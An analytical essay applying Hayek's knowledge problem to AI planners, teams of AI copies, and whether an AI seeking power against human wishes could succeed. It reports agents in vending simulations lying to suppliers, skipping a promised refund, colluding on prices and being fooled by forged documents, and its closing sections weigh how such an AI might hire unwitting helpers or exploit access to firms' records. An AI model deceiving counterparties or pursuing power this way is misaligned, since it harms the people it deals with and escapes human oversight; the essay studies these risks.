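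*Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) describes how planners could learn from customers. Citizens pay for goods with tokens that shops cancel instead of passing on. The planners adjust prices by trial and error, as Lange's board would have done, and then compare each price with the shadow price of the resources used to make the product. Suppose a jacket uses resources worth 20 tokens and sells out at that price. The shops raise the price until demand matches supply at 28 tokens, and because this is more than 20, the planners order more jackets. If the price had settled at 15, they would have ordered fewer. Planners would repeat this continually, without private owners or a market for cloth.

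This procedure answers part of Hayek's objection, since customers reveal what they want by buying. But it works only for products already in the shops. It could not have shown a demand for portable stereos in 1978, because there were none yet to price.

The economist Robert Murphy pressed this point, arguing that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that entrepreneurs in a market don't consider infinitely many either, because there are a finite number of them with a finite number of ideas. They add that engineers in a planned economy could work on products the planners hadn't thought of. This answers Murphy well, but somebody still has to decide which engineers get materials and workers for a first batch.

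Markets have an advantage here because an inventor can ask more than one backer. Suppose any backer or committee has a 90 per cent chance of rejecting a good but strange idea. If a single committee decides, the idea has a 10 per cent chance of being funded. If ten backers decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The ten backers will also fund more bad ideas, and the advantage shrinks if they think alike.

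A planner could copy this by giving ten boards separate budgets, but it would have to let them spend money on projects it considered foolish. Hayek thought competition did good partly by frustrating people's intentions, and a central authority may find it hard to tolerate having its own intentions frustrated. Dapprich and Greenwood also leave open what would motivate people to innovate, though they suggest extra consumer goods as a possible reward.

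Martinelli argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that planning would fail even with the best AI. He distinguishes agents that find new ways to reach a given goal, such as chess programs and company managers, from "proactive" agents that set new goals. In his view, entrepreneurs drive the market by being proactive, and no AI or public agency can replace them.

The distinction is less sharp than Martinelli's argument requires. Morita wanted to sell Sony's products, and making a stereo for students was one way to do that. An AI with the broad goal of finding out what people would enjoy could also set itself the narrower goal of making such a stereo. Martinelli also thinks it reasonable to assume that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, so his argument will persuade few people who expect it to be built.

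### When people respond to the plan

Trials can also mislead a planner because people change their behaviour once they know the plan. Suppose a planner sets each family's flour supply for next month according to how much the family buys this month. Families who work this out will protect their share by buying more than they need, and sales figures will no longer be a guide to how much they eat. The American economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in 1976 that a pattern economists observe under one policy may disappear under another.

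Cosmos Institute goes further, arguing that taking part in a market changes what people want, so a plan would destroy the system the planner needs to model. This applies to firms too. The Walkman changed what people expected of a stereo, and Sony's competitors then had to design for customers who wanted something new.

A planner can sometimes allow for people's response to its forecast. Suppose commuters can cross a river by bridge or tunnel, and the planner announces what share of them will use the bridge. Commuters avoid the route they expect to be crowded, and if the announced share is p, the share who use the bridge is 0.9 − 0.8p. An announcement of 20 per cent sends 74 per cent to the bridge. But an announcement of 50 per cent sends 50 per cent there, so that forecast comes true even though everybody has heard it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast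 exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in behaviour.

To find this forecast, the planner has to know how people respond to forecasts, and that response must not keep changing. It also cannot announce a correct forecast about someone determined to do the opposite. The planner could keep its forecast secret, but people can often infer a plan from what appears in the shops.

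An economy full of AI systems would make this worse if those systems served people with different aims. A family's AI could study the flour rule and find the most profitable response on the first day, then find another as soon as the planner closed the loophole. Better AI would help the planner and the families predict each other. The planner's success therefore depends less on how capable its AI is than on how far ahead it is of everyone else's. If only the planner had advanced AI, people would become easier to predict. People also often want the planner to know their plans, as when they book a seat on a train.

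### Can a mind explain something as complex as itself?

In *The Sensory Order*, a 1952 book about psychology, Hayek gave a more general reason to expect limits on prediction. He argued that any system that classifies things must be more complex than those things, and concluded that no mind can fully explain itself or anything equally complex.

If a machine has 100 switches that can be turned on or off independently, a second machine needs at least 100 switches to record their positions, and more to predict their next positions. Two identical machines therefore could not each hold a complete, up-to-date model of the other. A planner is also part of the economy, so a complete model of the economy would have to include the planner and its model.

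This rules out a complete and timely forecast of an economy that contains billions of people and other AI systems as complex as the planner. It does not rule out a planner that is much more complex than any one person and can predict that person in great detail, or useful forecasts that leave things out. An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without following each molecule, and a bakery can predict how much bread a city will eat without knowing who will eat it. Hayek accepted this, and thought people could explain the principles behind complex systems even when they could not predict the details.

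One computer can also simulate another of the same kind if it has enough extra storage and time, but the simulation runs more slowly than the original. A slow simulation may be fine for studying a past mistake, but it can't forecast tomorrow's orders if it takes a week to run.

### What a superhuman planner could speed up

A superhuman planner's most obvious advantage would be rejecting bad products before anyone made them. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed products are worth making, and the planner can pick 100 to test, including nine of those ten. It avoids 900 trials and misses one good product. Simulations could help it choose, at least when the relevant physics or habits are well understood. It could then test the 100 products at once in different towns and use the results from each town everywhere.

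The planner could also learn more from each trial. By a standard statistical rule, a simple experiment with two groups needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each, where p is the average share who buy and d is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. Testing whether a new package raises the share of buyers from 5 to 6 per cent therefore takes about 8,300 people per group. If the planner can already predict half of the variation between shoppers, it needs only about half as many. The number would approach zero only if its predictions were almost perfect, in which case it would hardly need the trial.

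Some knowledge takes time to get, however clever the planner is. A planner who wants to know whether people will still use a product after two years has to wait two years or rely on a forecast. Running trials side by side saves time only if none depends on another's result. If the second version of a product depends on what customers did with the first, the planner has to wait for customers to use the first. Each trial also uses workers and materials, and a failed trial might expose an AI that is trying to gain power in secret.

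A planner also cannot test everything on a small scale. It can try a new bus timetable in one town, but not a new national currency or a new way of setting every price in the country. The country has only one economy to try these on, and the planner may be unable to restore the old arrangements if they fail.

### Shops run by AI agents

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can find out what customers want and make money from it. In February 2025 the AI company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, orders stock and sets prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for one human tester in a single run. But in its worst run it finished with $476, less than it started with.

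The models often failed by misreading information they already had. They treated orders as delivered once the due date came, then failed to recover when they found no goods to sell. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the idea with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in the spring of 2025, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800.

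| What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|
| A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius did not take up the offer | Poor judgement |
| It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it had not checked the price | Poor judgement, since it could have looked the price up |
| It charged $3 for a cola that was free from a staff fridge nearby | At first a missing local fact, then poor judgement after a customer pointed it out |
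| It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up | Poor judgement |
| It didn't stock metal cubes until somebody asked for one | A missing fact that nobody could easily have guessed |

One employee asked for a tungsten cube, more or less as a joke, and others then wanted metal objects too. This demand is the closest thing in the trial to what Hayek had in mind. Claudius learned about it as any shopkeeper would, then lost money through bad pricing. Most of its losses came from using facts badly, so we can learn little from them about the knowledge problem.

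Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It also had better records of item costs and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic introduced the new tools and models together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

It did much worse at the Wall Street Journal, where reporters set out to fool it. They persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, partly by showing it forged company documents, and it lost hundreds of dollars. This was largely an incentive problem, since the reporters gained by lying, but a good manager would probably have checked with the supposed board.

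In November 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a harder simulation that lasts a year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Models again start with $500, and their average final balances were:

| Model | Tested | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |

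Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than even the best of these results. But the agents had stopped making many of the older mistakes. The better ones bargained with suppliers and looked for others when a price was too high.

Claude Opus 4.6's better judgement made it more profitable but also less trustworthy. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund that it never paid, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it organised an agreement with the other agents to keep prices up.

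None of these simulations can test Hayek's claim about discovery. The customers follow rules that a programmer wrote beforehand, so an agent can learn how they react to a price but can't discover a want that the programmer didn't include. Hayek said in 1968 that an experiment of this kind would be of little interest, because the observer already knows the facts that competition is supposed to discover.

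A real shop doesn't have this limitation. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave a leased shop in San Francisco to Luna, an agent built on a Claude model. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired human staff. Nobody had programmed the tastes of passers-by, so Luna had to stock goods to find out whether they would sell.

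## Would many copies of one AI, each on the spot, solve the problem?

Luna could find out what passers-by on one San Francisco street would buy because it ran the shop there. An AI planner with enough computers could put a copy of itself in every shop, factory and bank branch. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot" because a central authority would lack his knowledge, but with these copies the central authority would itself be on the spot.

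Putting a copy at each site changes Hayek's case most where knowledge and incentives overlap. If a copy really had the planner's aims, it could learn as much about a factory as a Soviet director knew, without his reasons for hiding it. But the copy in Leeds would still not know how much steel the copy in Hull had in its yard.

### One aim, different information

In economics, a team is a group whose members share one goal but have different information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams in the 1950s, in papers such as *Team Decision Problems* (1955), and Kenneth Arrow restated it clearly in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982). Each member observes something and then makes a decision by a rule chosen in advance. The problem is to find the rules that together give the best result on average. Economists using team theory take as given what the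 members can tell each other and work out how well they can do. Those who developed older theories of price adjustment looked for the perfect allocation as if communication used almost no resources.

Suppose two copies of an AI run warehouses that order from the same factory. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for how far each warehouse's needs are above or below normal this week, and a₁ and a₂ for how far the copies' orders are above or below normal. The copies want to minimise

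(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + q(a₁ + a₂)²

The first two terms are the cost of ordering too much or too little for each warehouse. The third is the factory's cost of changing its total output, weighted by q. The two θ's are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each copy sees only its own.

- Under a fixed plan, both copies always order the normal amount. Both a's are 0, and the expected loss is 2.
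- If each copy acts on its own signal, the best rule is to order a fraction b of the change in local need. The expected loss is 2(1 − b)² + 2qb², which is lowest when b = 1/(1 + q). It then comes to 2q/(1 + q).
- If they share their signals, each copy orders its own θ minus q(θ₁ + θ₂)/(1 + 2q). The expected loss is 2q/(1 + 2q).

| q | Fixed plan | Own signal only | Shared signals | Share of the possible improvement from local action alone |
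|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 17% |

When q is 0.1, the warehouses hardly affect each other, and copies that never communicate do almost as well as copies that share everything. When q is 10, being on the spot achieves little. Each copy orders only an eleventh of the change it needs, in case the other is ordering more too. Suppose one warehouse needs one unit more than normal and the other needs one unit less. If the copies knew this, each could order exactly what it needed and the factory would not have to change anything. Without that information, they lose about 1.65 between them, although they have the same aim and neither has made a mistake.

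### How much they would have to send

The warehouse copies can solve their problem by exchanging one number each. Copies must exchange far more when an item's value depends on which other items come with it, as a press is worth more to a workshop that also gets the crane to load it. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied how to divide indivisible items among agents who each know only what the items are worth to them. They proved that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable division must also reveal prices at which each agent would choose the items it gets. In general, every combination of items needs its own price, and that price can differ between agents. The proof assumes that the agents tell the truth, so it applies to copies that share a single aim.

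With 30 items there are more than a billion combinations. In the worst case, finding the best division takes at least as much communication as describing one agent's value for every combination. A rough answer can be almost as expensive. Giving everything to whichever of two agents values the whole set more always achieves at least half of the best possible value. But guaranteeing any more than half can take as many bits as there are ways of choosing half the items:

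| Items | Bits needed in the worst case | Time at 10 billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 14 seconds |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 137 days |
| 80 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 340,000 years |

Nisan and Segal calculated that typing the data for 40 items would take 164 years. Copies of an AI in data centres could send it in seconds, but the data for 80 items would take too long even for them.

These are worst cases, in which any pattern of values is possible. If the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough and the communication stays manageable. If they are identical, agents can get within any chosen percentage of the best value with very few messages. Segal later described the result about prices as a formal version of Hayek's insight. The result also limits that insight, because a single price per good, like the price of tin, is enough only in the easier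 cases.

Because copies reason in the same way, one can work out the values another would reach from the same facts, which most people can't do for each other. If the value of 80 machines to a workshop follows from its order book and the machines' specifications, the copy there can send those documents instead of the values. The worst case would arise only if the local facts were enormously complicated.

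### Why joint plans are hard to compute

A team also has to work out its rules, and copying makes this computation harder. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied agents that act over several steps in a world that changes partly by chance. If one agent sees the whole situation, the time needed to find the best plan grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that no method can guarantee this when two or more agents see different things. Under an assumption that most computer scientists accept, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

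Suppose two agents each act ten times, choosing between two actions, and see one of two signals between one action and the next. An agent's rule must give an action for each of 1,023 possible signal histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible rules for each agent and 2²⁰⁴⁶ pairs of rules. An agent that sees everything can ignore the history and find the best action for each situation by working backwards from the last step. The two agents can't do this separately, because the best action for one after a given history depends on what the other would do after each history it might have seen.

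The result concerns the exact best plan in the hardest cases, when agents cannot simply tell each other everything. It holds even if their combined observations would reveal the whole situation. Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan can be just as hard. Many practical problems are easier, though. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified some quick-to-solve problems in which agents work towards a set goal and one agent's actions don't affect what happens to another or what it sees. A planner could try to arrange its factories like this, for instance by keeping enough stock between them that a breakdown in one didn't stop the next.

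Talking is the obvious remedy, but it takes time that the copies could spend acting. In an earlier version of the proof, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave the example of two robots that must stop pushing a box whenever they communicate. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) combined team theory with this kind of planning to work out when a message is worth sending. If messages were instantaneous and used no resources, the copies could share everything they saw, and the team would face the same problem as a single agent with all their observations.

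### Delay and broken links

A message takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world by optical fibre, and at least three minutes to reach Mars by radio. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to centralise most decisions, accept that delays and failing links would favour some local control even if AI made every decision. A tenth of a second matters in share trading but hardly at all in ordering steel. For most of an economy, the longer delay would come from recalculating a national plan, which might take hours or weeks.

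The warehouse example shows how quickly old information loses its value. Suppose each copy knows its own need now but has only an earlier report of the other's, and the correlation between a warehouse's need then and now is ρ. If both copies can see both old reports, the expected loss is

ρ² × 2q/(1 + 2q) + (1 − ρ²) × 2q/(1 + q)

When q is 10, the loss is 0.95 with up-to-date reports, 1.12 if ρ is 0.9, 1.60 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.82 with no reports. Reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provide only about a quarter of the benefit of up-to-date ones.

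Longer gaps between messages also make planning harder. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for agents that share everything they know every K steps. The number of cases to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. Under the simplest such formula, 2 to the power 2ᴷ, there would be 16 cases for two steps, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

A different problem arises if the link sometimes loses messages. If the Leeds copy proposes a joint change, it can't be sure that Hull received the proposal until Hull confirms, and Hull can't be sure that the confirmation arrived. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that further confirmations never make both sides certain, because the last one could always be lost. The copies can agree in advance what to do if they hear nothing, such as ordering 1/(1 + q) of the local change. Identical copies would find this easier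 than strangers would, since each can work out what the other would consider sensible.

### Copies that drift apart, and copies that make the same mistake

That advantage lasts only while the copies stay alike. A copy that spends a year in a steelworks may learn which furnace runs hot and which supplier exaggerates. If training on this experience changes how it makes decisions, the other copies will predict it less accurately. Resetting every copy to the same version each night would prevent this, but it would also erase any knowledge the planner had not yet collected.

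The copies' aims could also drift apart. If a planner trains each copy by rewarding it for its own factory's output, the copy may come to value that output above the plan. It would then have the same reason as a Soviet director to ask for more copper than it needs and hide the surplus. Even without further training, two copies of one model have different aims if they are instructed to maximise different bank balances.

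Copies that don't drift tend to be wrong together. Suppose there are 1,000 warehouses instead of two, q is 1, and each copy misjudges its order by d. If the errors are independent and average zero, many of them cancel out in the factory's total, and they add about 2,000d² to the expected loss. If every copy makes the same error, the total order is wrong by 1,000d, and this adds 1,001,000d², about 500 times as much.

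There is some evidence that AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance explains part of this, but copies of a single model probably have even more in common than these different models did. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, an AI manager meant to impose discipline. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. A second copy is likely to be a weak check on the first if both have the same inclinations.

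### Would the copies need prices?

In a market, a can-maker learns from the price of tin that tin has become scarcer, and the price also gives him a reason to use less. Copies that share one aim need only the information. In the warehouse example, suppose a centre charges each copy an internal price p for every extra unit it orders. The copy minimises (a − θ)² + pa, so it orders θ − p/2. The right price is the cost to the factory of one more unit, which is 2q(a₁ + a₂). If q is 1 and the two needs are 1 and 0.5 above normal, the price is 1, and the copies order 0.5 and 0. These are the same amounts they would order if they had shared their signals.

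Communicating through a centre saves no messages when there are only two copies. With 1,000 copies, each can send one number to the centre and receive one price back, which takes 2,000 messages in total. If every copy told every other copy its needs directly, it would take 999,000. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar calculation for firms, which need far fewer links if each local manager deals only with headquarters.

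An out-of-date price can be worse than no price. If the centre leaves p at its average of zero and the copies respond only to that price, each orders exactly what it needs and the expected loss is 2q. When q is 0.1, the loss is 0.2, close to the best possible, but when q is 10, the loss is 20, ten times that of a fixed plan. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between setting prices and setting quantities depends on this kind of trade-off. Copies that know the whole problem could limit the loss by returning to the cautious local rule when the price is old.

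A quantity can sometimes serve in place of a price. In Arrow's example, several managers supply parts for one product, and each knows only their own stock. Suppose a tractor takes one engine and one frame, each workshop's stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each engine or frame has another use worth 0.3 of a tractor. By Arrow's formula, the best rule without communication is for each workshop to send up to 40 of its parts and put the rest to their other use. On average, this gains the equivalent of 6.9 tractors over making none. If the workshops knew each other's stocks, they would gain 13.3. Arrow adds that a centre with partial reports could recalculate the limit and send it out.

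An organisation of copies would probably want shadow prices for goods that many of them use, and limits or direct messages where a few factories depend closely on each other. It would not need owners or profits to keep the copies honest. Nisan and Segal describe how to make selfish agents behave as a team by paying each one the total value that all the others get. These payments are extremely expensive, and copies that already share one aim would not need them.

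Real markets also provide a check that internal prices lack. Walmart can see what its rivals charge, but if every copy undervalues labour in the same way, the shadow price of labour will be wrong everywhere. The planner might notice only when people refused to do the work.

### Experiments with agent markets and teams

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. In one set of tests, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The best models came close to the most valuable possible set of purchases, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better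 quality. Sellers also managed to manipulate some of the models.

These agents had different interests, so the experiment was closer to Hayek's market than to a team of copies. But copies with a common aim could also take the first offer and waste the information in the others.

The results for teams depend heavily on the task. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two 2025 papers, by Cemri and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, in which teams of language-model agents often failed to beat one capable agent with good tools. But in June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its internal test of research questions. The team also used far more computing, processing about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that the amount of text explained most of the variation in performance on a related test. Some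 of the gain therefore came from doing more work, and dividing it among agents was a way to get it done.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams given the same computing budget. A team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Errors spread much further when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their work.

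This is roughly what the warehouse example predicts, since separate parts resemble a low q and dependent steps resemble a high one. But the teams probably also did worse for reasons outside team theory, such as using their budget for messages and misunderstanding each other. These studies used models from 2025, and later models may coordinate better. The tasks also lasted only minutes or hours, so the studies can't show what would happen with copies that had each spent a year in a different factory.

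### What copies would leave unsolved

Copies would do most to reduce the conflict between the planner and whoever is on the spot, as long as both kept the same aims. They would also help a good deal with tacit knowledge. A copy that has learned to judge molten steel by its colour may be no better than a furnace hand at explaining how it does so. But the planner could duplicate the trained copy, unlike the furnace hand, and use it in another steelworks without anybody having to put the skill into words.

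Having a copy on the spot would make dispersed and fast-changing facts a smaller problem. Each copy can act on a breakdown as soon as it sees it, and it needs to tell the others only what affects them. The difficulty remains where many decisions depend on each other, and it is greatest when the facts behind those decisions change faster than the copies can share them and recalculate.

People would also still know many things that the copies did not. A customer may not want to say what she would pay, and an outside supplier may pretend that his costs have risen. A copy in every shop could watch them more closely than a distant ministry could, but they would still have reasons to hide information. The incentive problem would shift from relations within the organisation to its dealings with outsiders.

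Copies would help least with facts that nobody has discovered. They could run thousands of trials at once, but they might all choose the same ones. Ten independent backers are much more likely than one to fund a strange but good idea, but that advantage disappears if the ten are copies that judge it identically. A planner could train its copies to think differently, but the more they differed, the less reliably each could predict what the others would do.

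## Would an AI carrying out a plan to gain power meet the same problem?

Copies of one AI might have no reason to deceive each other, but outsiders could still have reasons to deceive them. An AI that tried to gain power against people's wishes would meet many more such outsiders, because almost anyone who learned of the plan would try to stop it. Gaining power here means getting control of enough money, institutions, machines or force that governments can no longer overrule the AI. Hayek's work suggests an argument that such a plan would fail much as Gosplan's did. It has three premises:

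1. Gaining power on a large scale depends on many local facts, such as which official can approve a contract and whether a supplier can really deliver.
2. Those facts are dispersed, tacit, changing or undiscovered.
3. Computing power cannot stand in for them.

If all three are true, missing facts would slow or stop a superhuman planner once it began to act, however good its plan looked beforehand. A plan that was only slowed, taking ten years instead of ten weeks, would give people far more time to notice it but might still succeed.

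The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closest to making this argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023). He compares people who expect one AI to take over the world with the socialists whom Hayek criticised. In his view, both treat the world as a chessboard on which the cleverest player wins. A chess program sees the whole board and knows all the rules, so better algorithms and faster computers can always make it stronger. Lee argues that inventing things or running organisations depends at least as much on knowledge as on cleverness, and that much of this knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and firms.

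Lee also argues that knowledge doesn't transfer between fields the way computing power does, since knowing French literature won't help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with no single system ahead in everything. This argument is weak because an AI system can learn both literature and rocketry, while a person has time to master only one or two fields. A reader commenting on Understanding AI added that anyone who reached the frontier of every field could probably come up with many new ideas. A better reason to expect specialists is that rocket companies have private files, and an AI trained on public text won't learn what is in them.

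Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, also apply Hayek to AI. They consider a "singleton", a single AI system or committee with total control over the world. They argue that a singleton would have to watch and listen to people almost everywhere, and perhaps put probes in their brains, to allocate every resource. Their argument is about running the world, which is a different task from taking it over.

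### How much would it need to know?

A national plan for 12 million products needs hundreds of billions of figures. A plan to gain power needs far fewer, because it can leave most of the economy alone. An AI trying to take control of a company doesn't have to work out how many winter coats Smolensk needs. It can also judge almost everything by whether it helps with that one aim, much as Soviet leaders did when they put tanks first.

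An AI seeking power also doesn't have to replace the market. Gosplan had to decide who got which steel because the state had abolished the market that would otherwise have allocated it. An AI with money can buy steel at the going price without knowing who else wants it. If it needs wiring done, it can hire an electrician who already has the tacit knowledge for the job. Hayek admired prices because they let people act sensibly while knowing very little, and they would do the same for an AI with bad intentions. In a market economy, part of his argument therefore suggests that the AI's task would be easier, since anyone who can pay can use knowledge held by millions of other people.

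But some of the facts that matter most for power have no price. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup. They formally controlled nearly all the country's armed force, yet the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The plotters could not have bought reliable information about which units would obey, and some of the soldiers probably didn't know themselves until the order came.

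People also guard what they know, and Lee expects armed forces and weapons makers to keep their knowledge from a rogue AI. When a reader suggested that an AI could persuade people to help it, Lee replied that important information is scattered in small pieces across an organisation, so an AI could not collect it much faster than a person could. A company would probably tell its staff to stop answering if a stranger started asking them oddly specific questions.

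That is plausible for a stranger but much less so for an AI that the company has installed. A support assistant that learns from stored chats doesn't have to question anyone. An AI that thousands of firms use in their daily work could see much of what their staff know, although it could combine knowledge from different firms only if it had access to all their records. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends partly on how much access people give AI systems, which they can change.

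Hiring people also raises the incentive problem. The electrician may overcharge, do the job badly or tell someone about his strange employer. Lee doubts that people will help much unless they understand what they are doing and why. However, most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. A few people at the top had to know, but in an AI's plan, copies of the AI could fill those roles.

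### Rivals who are ignorant too

Economists judge a planned economy against what the country could have produced. A contender for power faces an easier standard, because it only has to do better than its rivals, who also don't know which soldiers will obey. A reader made this argument in response to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on how chaos limits prediction. He imagined an AI with robot bodies all over the world and said it would still not know everything, but would be far ahead of people.

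*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, gives a reason to expect a smaller lead. They argue that in a complex world, small differences that nobody has measured grow until they make any forecast unreliable. This argument would hold even for a planner that had every fact anybody knows, and they don't mention Hayek. Large computer models predict the weather much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage fades at longer ranges. Barak and Edelman expect business strategy and politics to behave the same way, so extra intelligence would help enormously with designing a bridge but much less with a plan that takes years.

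Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, while the heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But scores were higher among the heads of larger firms, since those running firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average. Comparisons among people are also weak evidence about a system that differs from all of them far more than they differ from each other.

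Barak and Edelman argue more convincingly that people who opposed an AI with long-term goals would have AI systems of their own, which could write software, design machines and look for intruders without having long-term goals. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm that AI runs entirely. If extra intelligence adds little to strategy over several years, the first firm should keep up. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI need only outdo ignorant rivals, but it holds only if those rivals have AI of similar quality, believe its warnings and act in time.

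Their argument is also strongest against elaborate plans in which each move depends on forecasts of many later ones. A planner can avoid most of those forecasts by gathering money and allies now and deciding later how to use them. A small advantage also adds up over many contests. Suppose an AI has a 55 per cent chance of beating a rival in each of a series of independent, equally important contests. Over ten contests, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of winning more than half. Over 1,000, the chance is more than 99.9 per cent. A slightly better forecaster could therefore make a lot of money from years of small trades and still be nearly as likely as its rival to lose a single decisive struggle.

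Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are similarly doubtful about forecasting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeat their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They think good forecasters can already get almost everything out of the available data, so more computing would help much less than it does in chess.

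Scott Alexander disagreed. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. He argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes the tools people use, so it rises as AI improves. Their reply assumes that people get tools about as good as the AI they are up against. An AI acting in secret would also know what it was going to do next, and other forecasters would not.

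### Learning that takes time

Premise 3 is most convincing where nobody has the facts yet. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament, and Lee thinks new technology will still take such trial and error however clever the inventor is. In October 2023 he made this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that takes over using machines built atom by atom. Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could choose a design that works despite uncertainty, like a toy brick that clicks into place without anyone measuring it.

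Engineers do use this method, for example when they make a bridge's beams thicker than necessary so that they can build it with less precise knowledge of the steel. But a safety margin uses extra material, and it protects only against the kinds of failure that the designer has thought of. Simulations could replace some physical tests, but in the comments on Understanding AI, Lee argued that somebody has to check a simulation's simplifications against the real thing, and that a supplier may send a part that differs from its specification. A reader answered that engineers put up new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes fall down. They can do this because they have a century of experience with steel frames, so the example shows that old tests can replace new ones in a familiar field.

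The economist Robin Hanson made a different argument about innovation in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools, until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart's team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing as part of a plan to build tools that would help it build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of toolmakers and users.

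This is close to Hayek's point about undiscovered knowledge, but Hanson was explaining how tools improve, not how a planner collects facts. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools lacked enough "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to improving it further. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was unsure what the term meant, and did not see why AI systems would build on their own successes any better than human teams do.

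Yudkowsky's reply is strongest for software, because copies of an AI could be their own community of users. If a copy writes a faster program, thousands of others can try it within the hour and report what went wrong. They can't quickly test a machine that has to work in a stranger's workshop for a year before anyone knows which part wears out.

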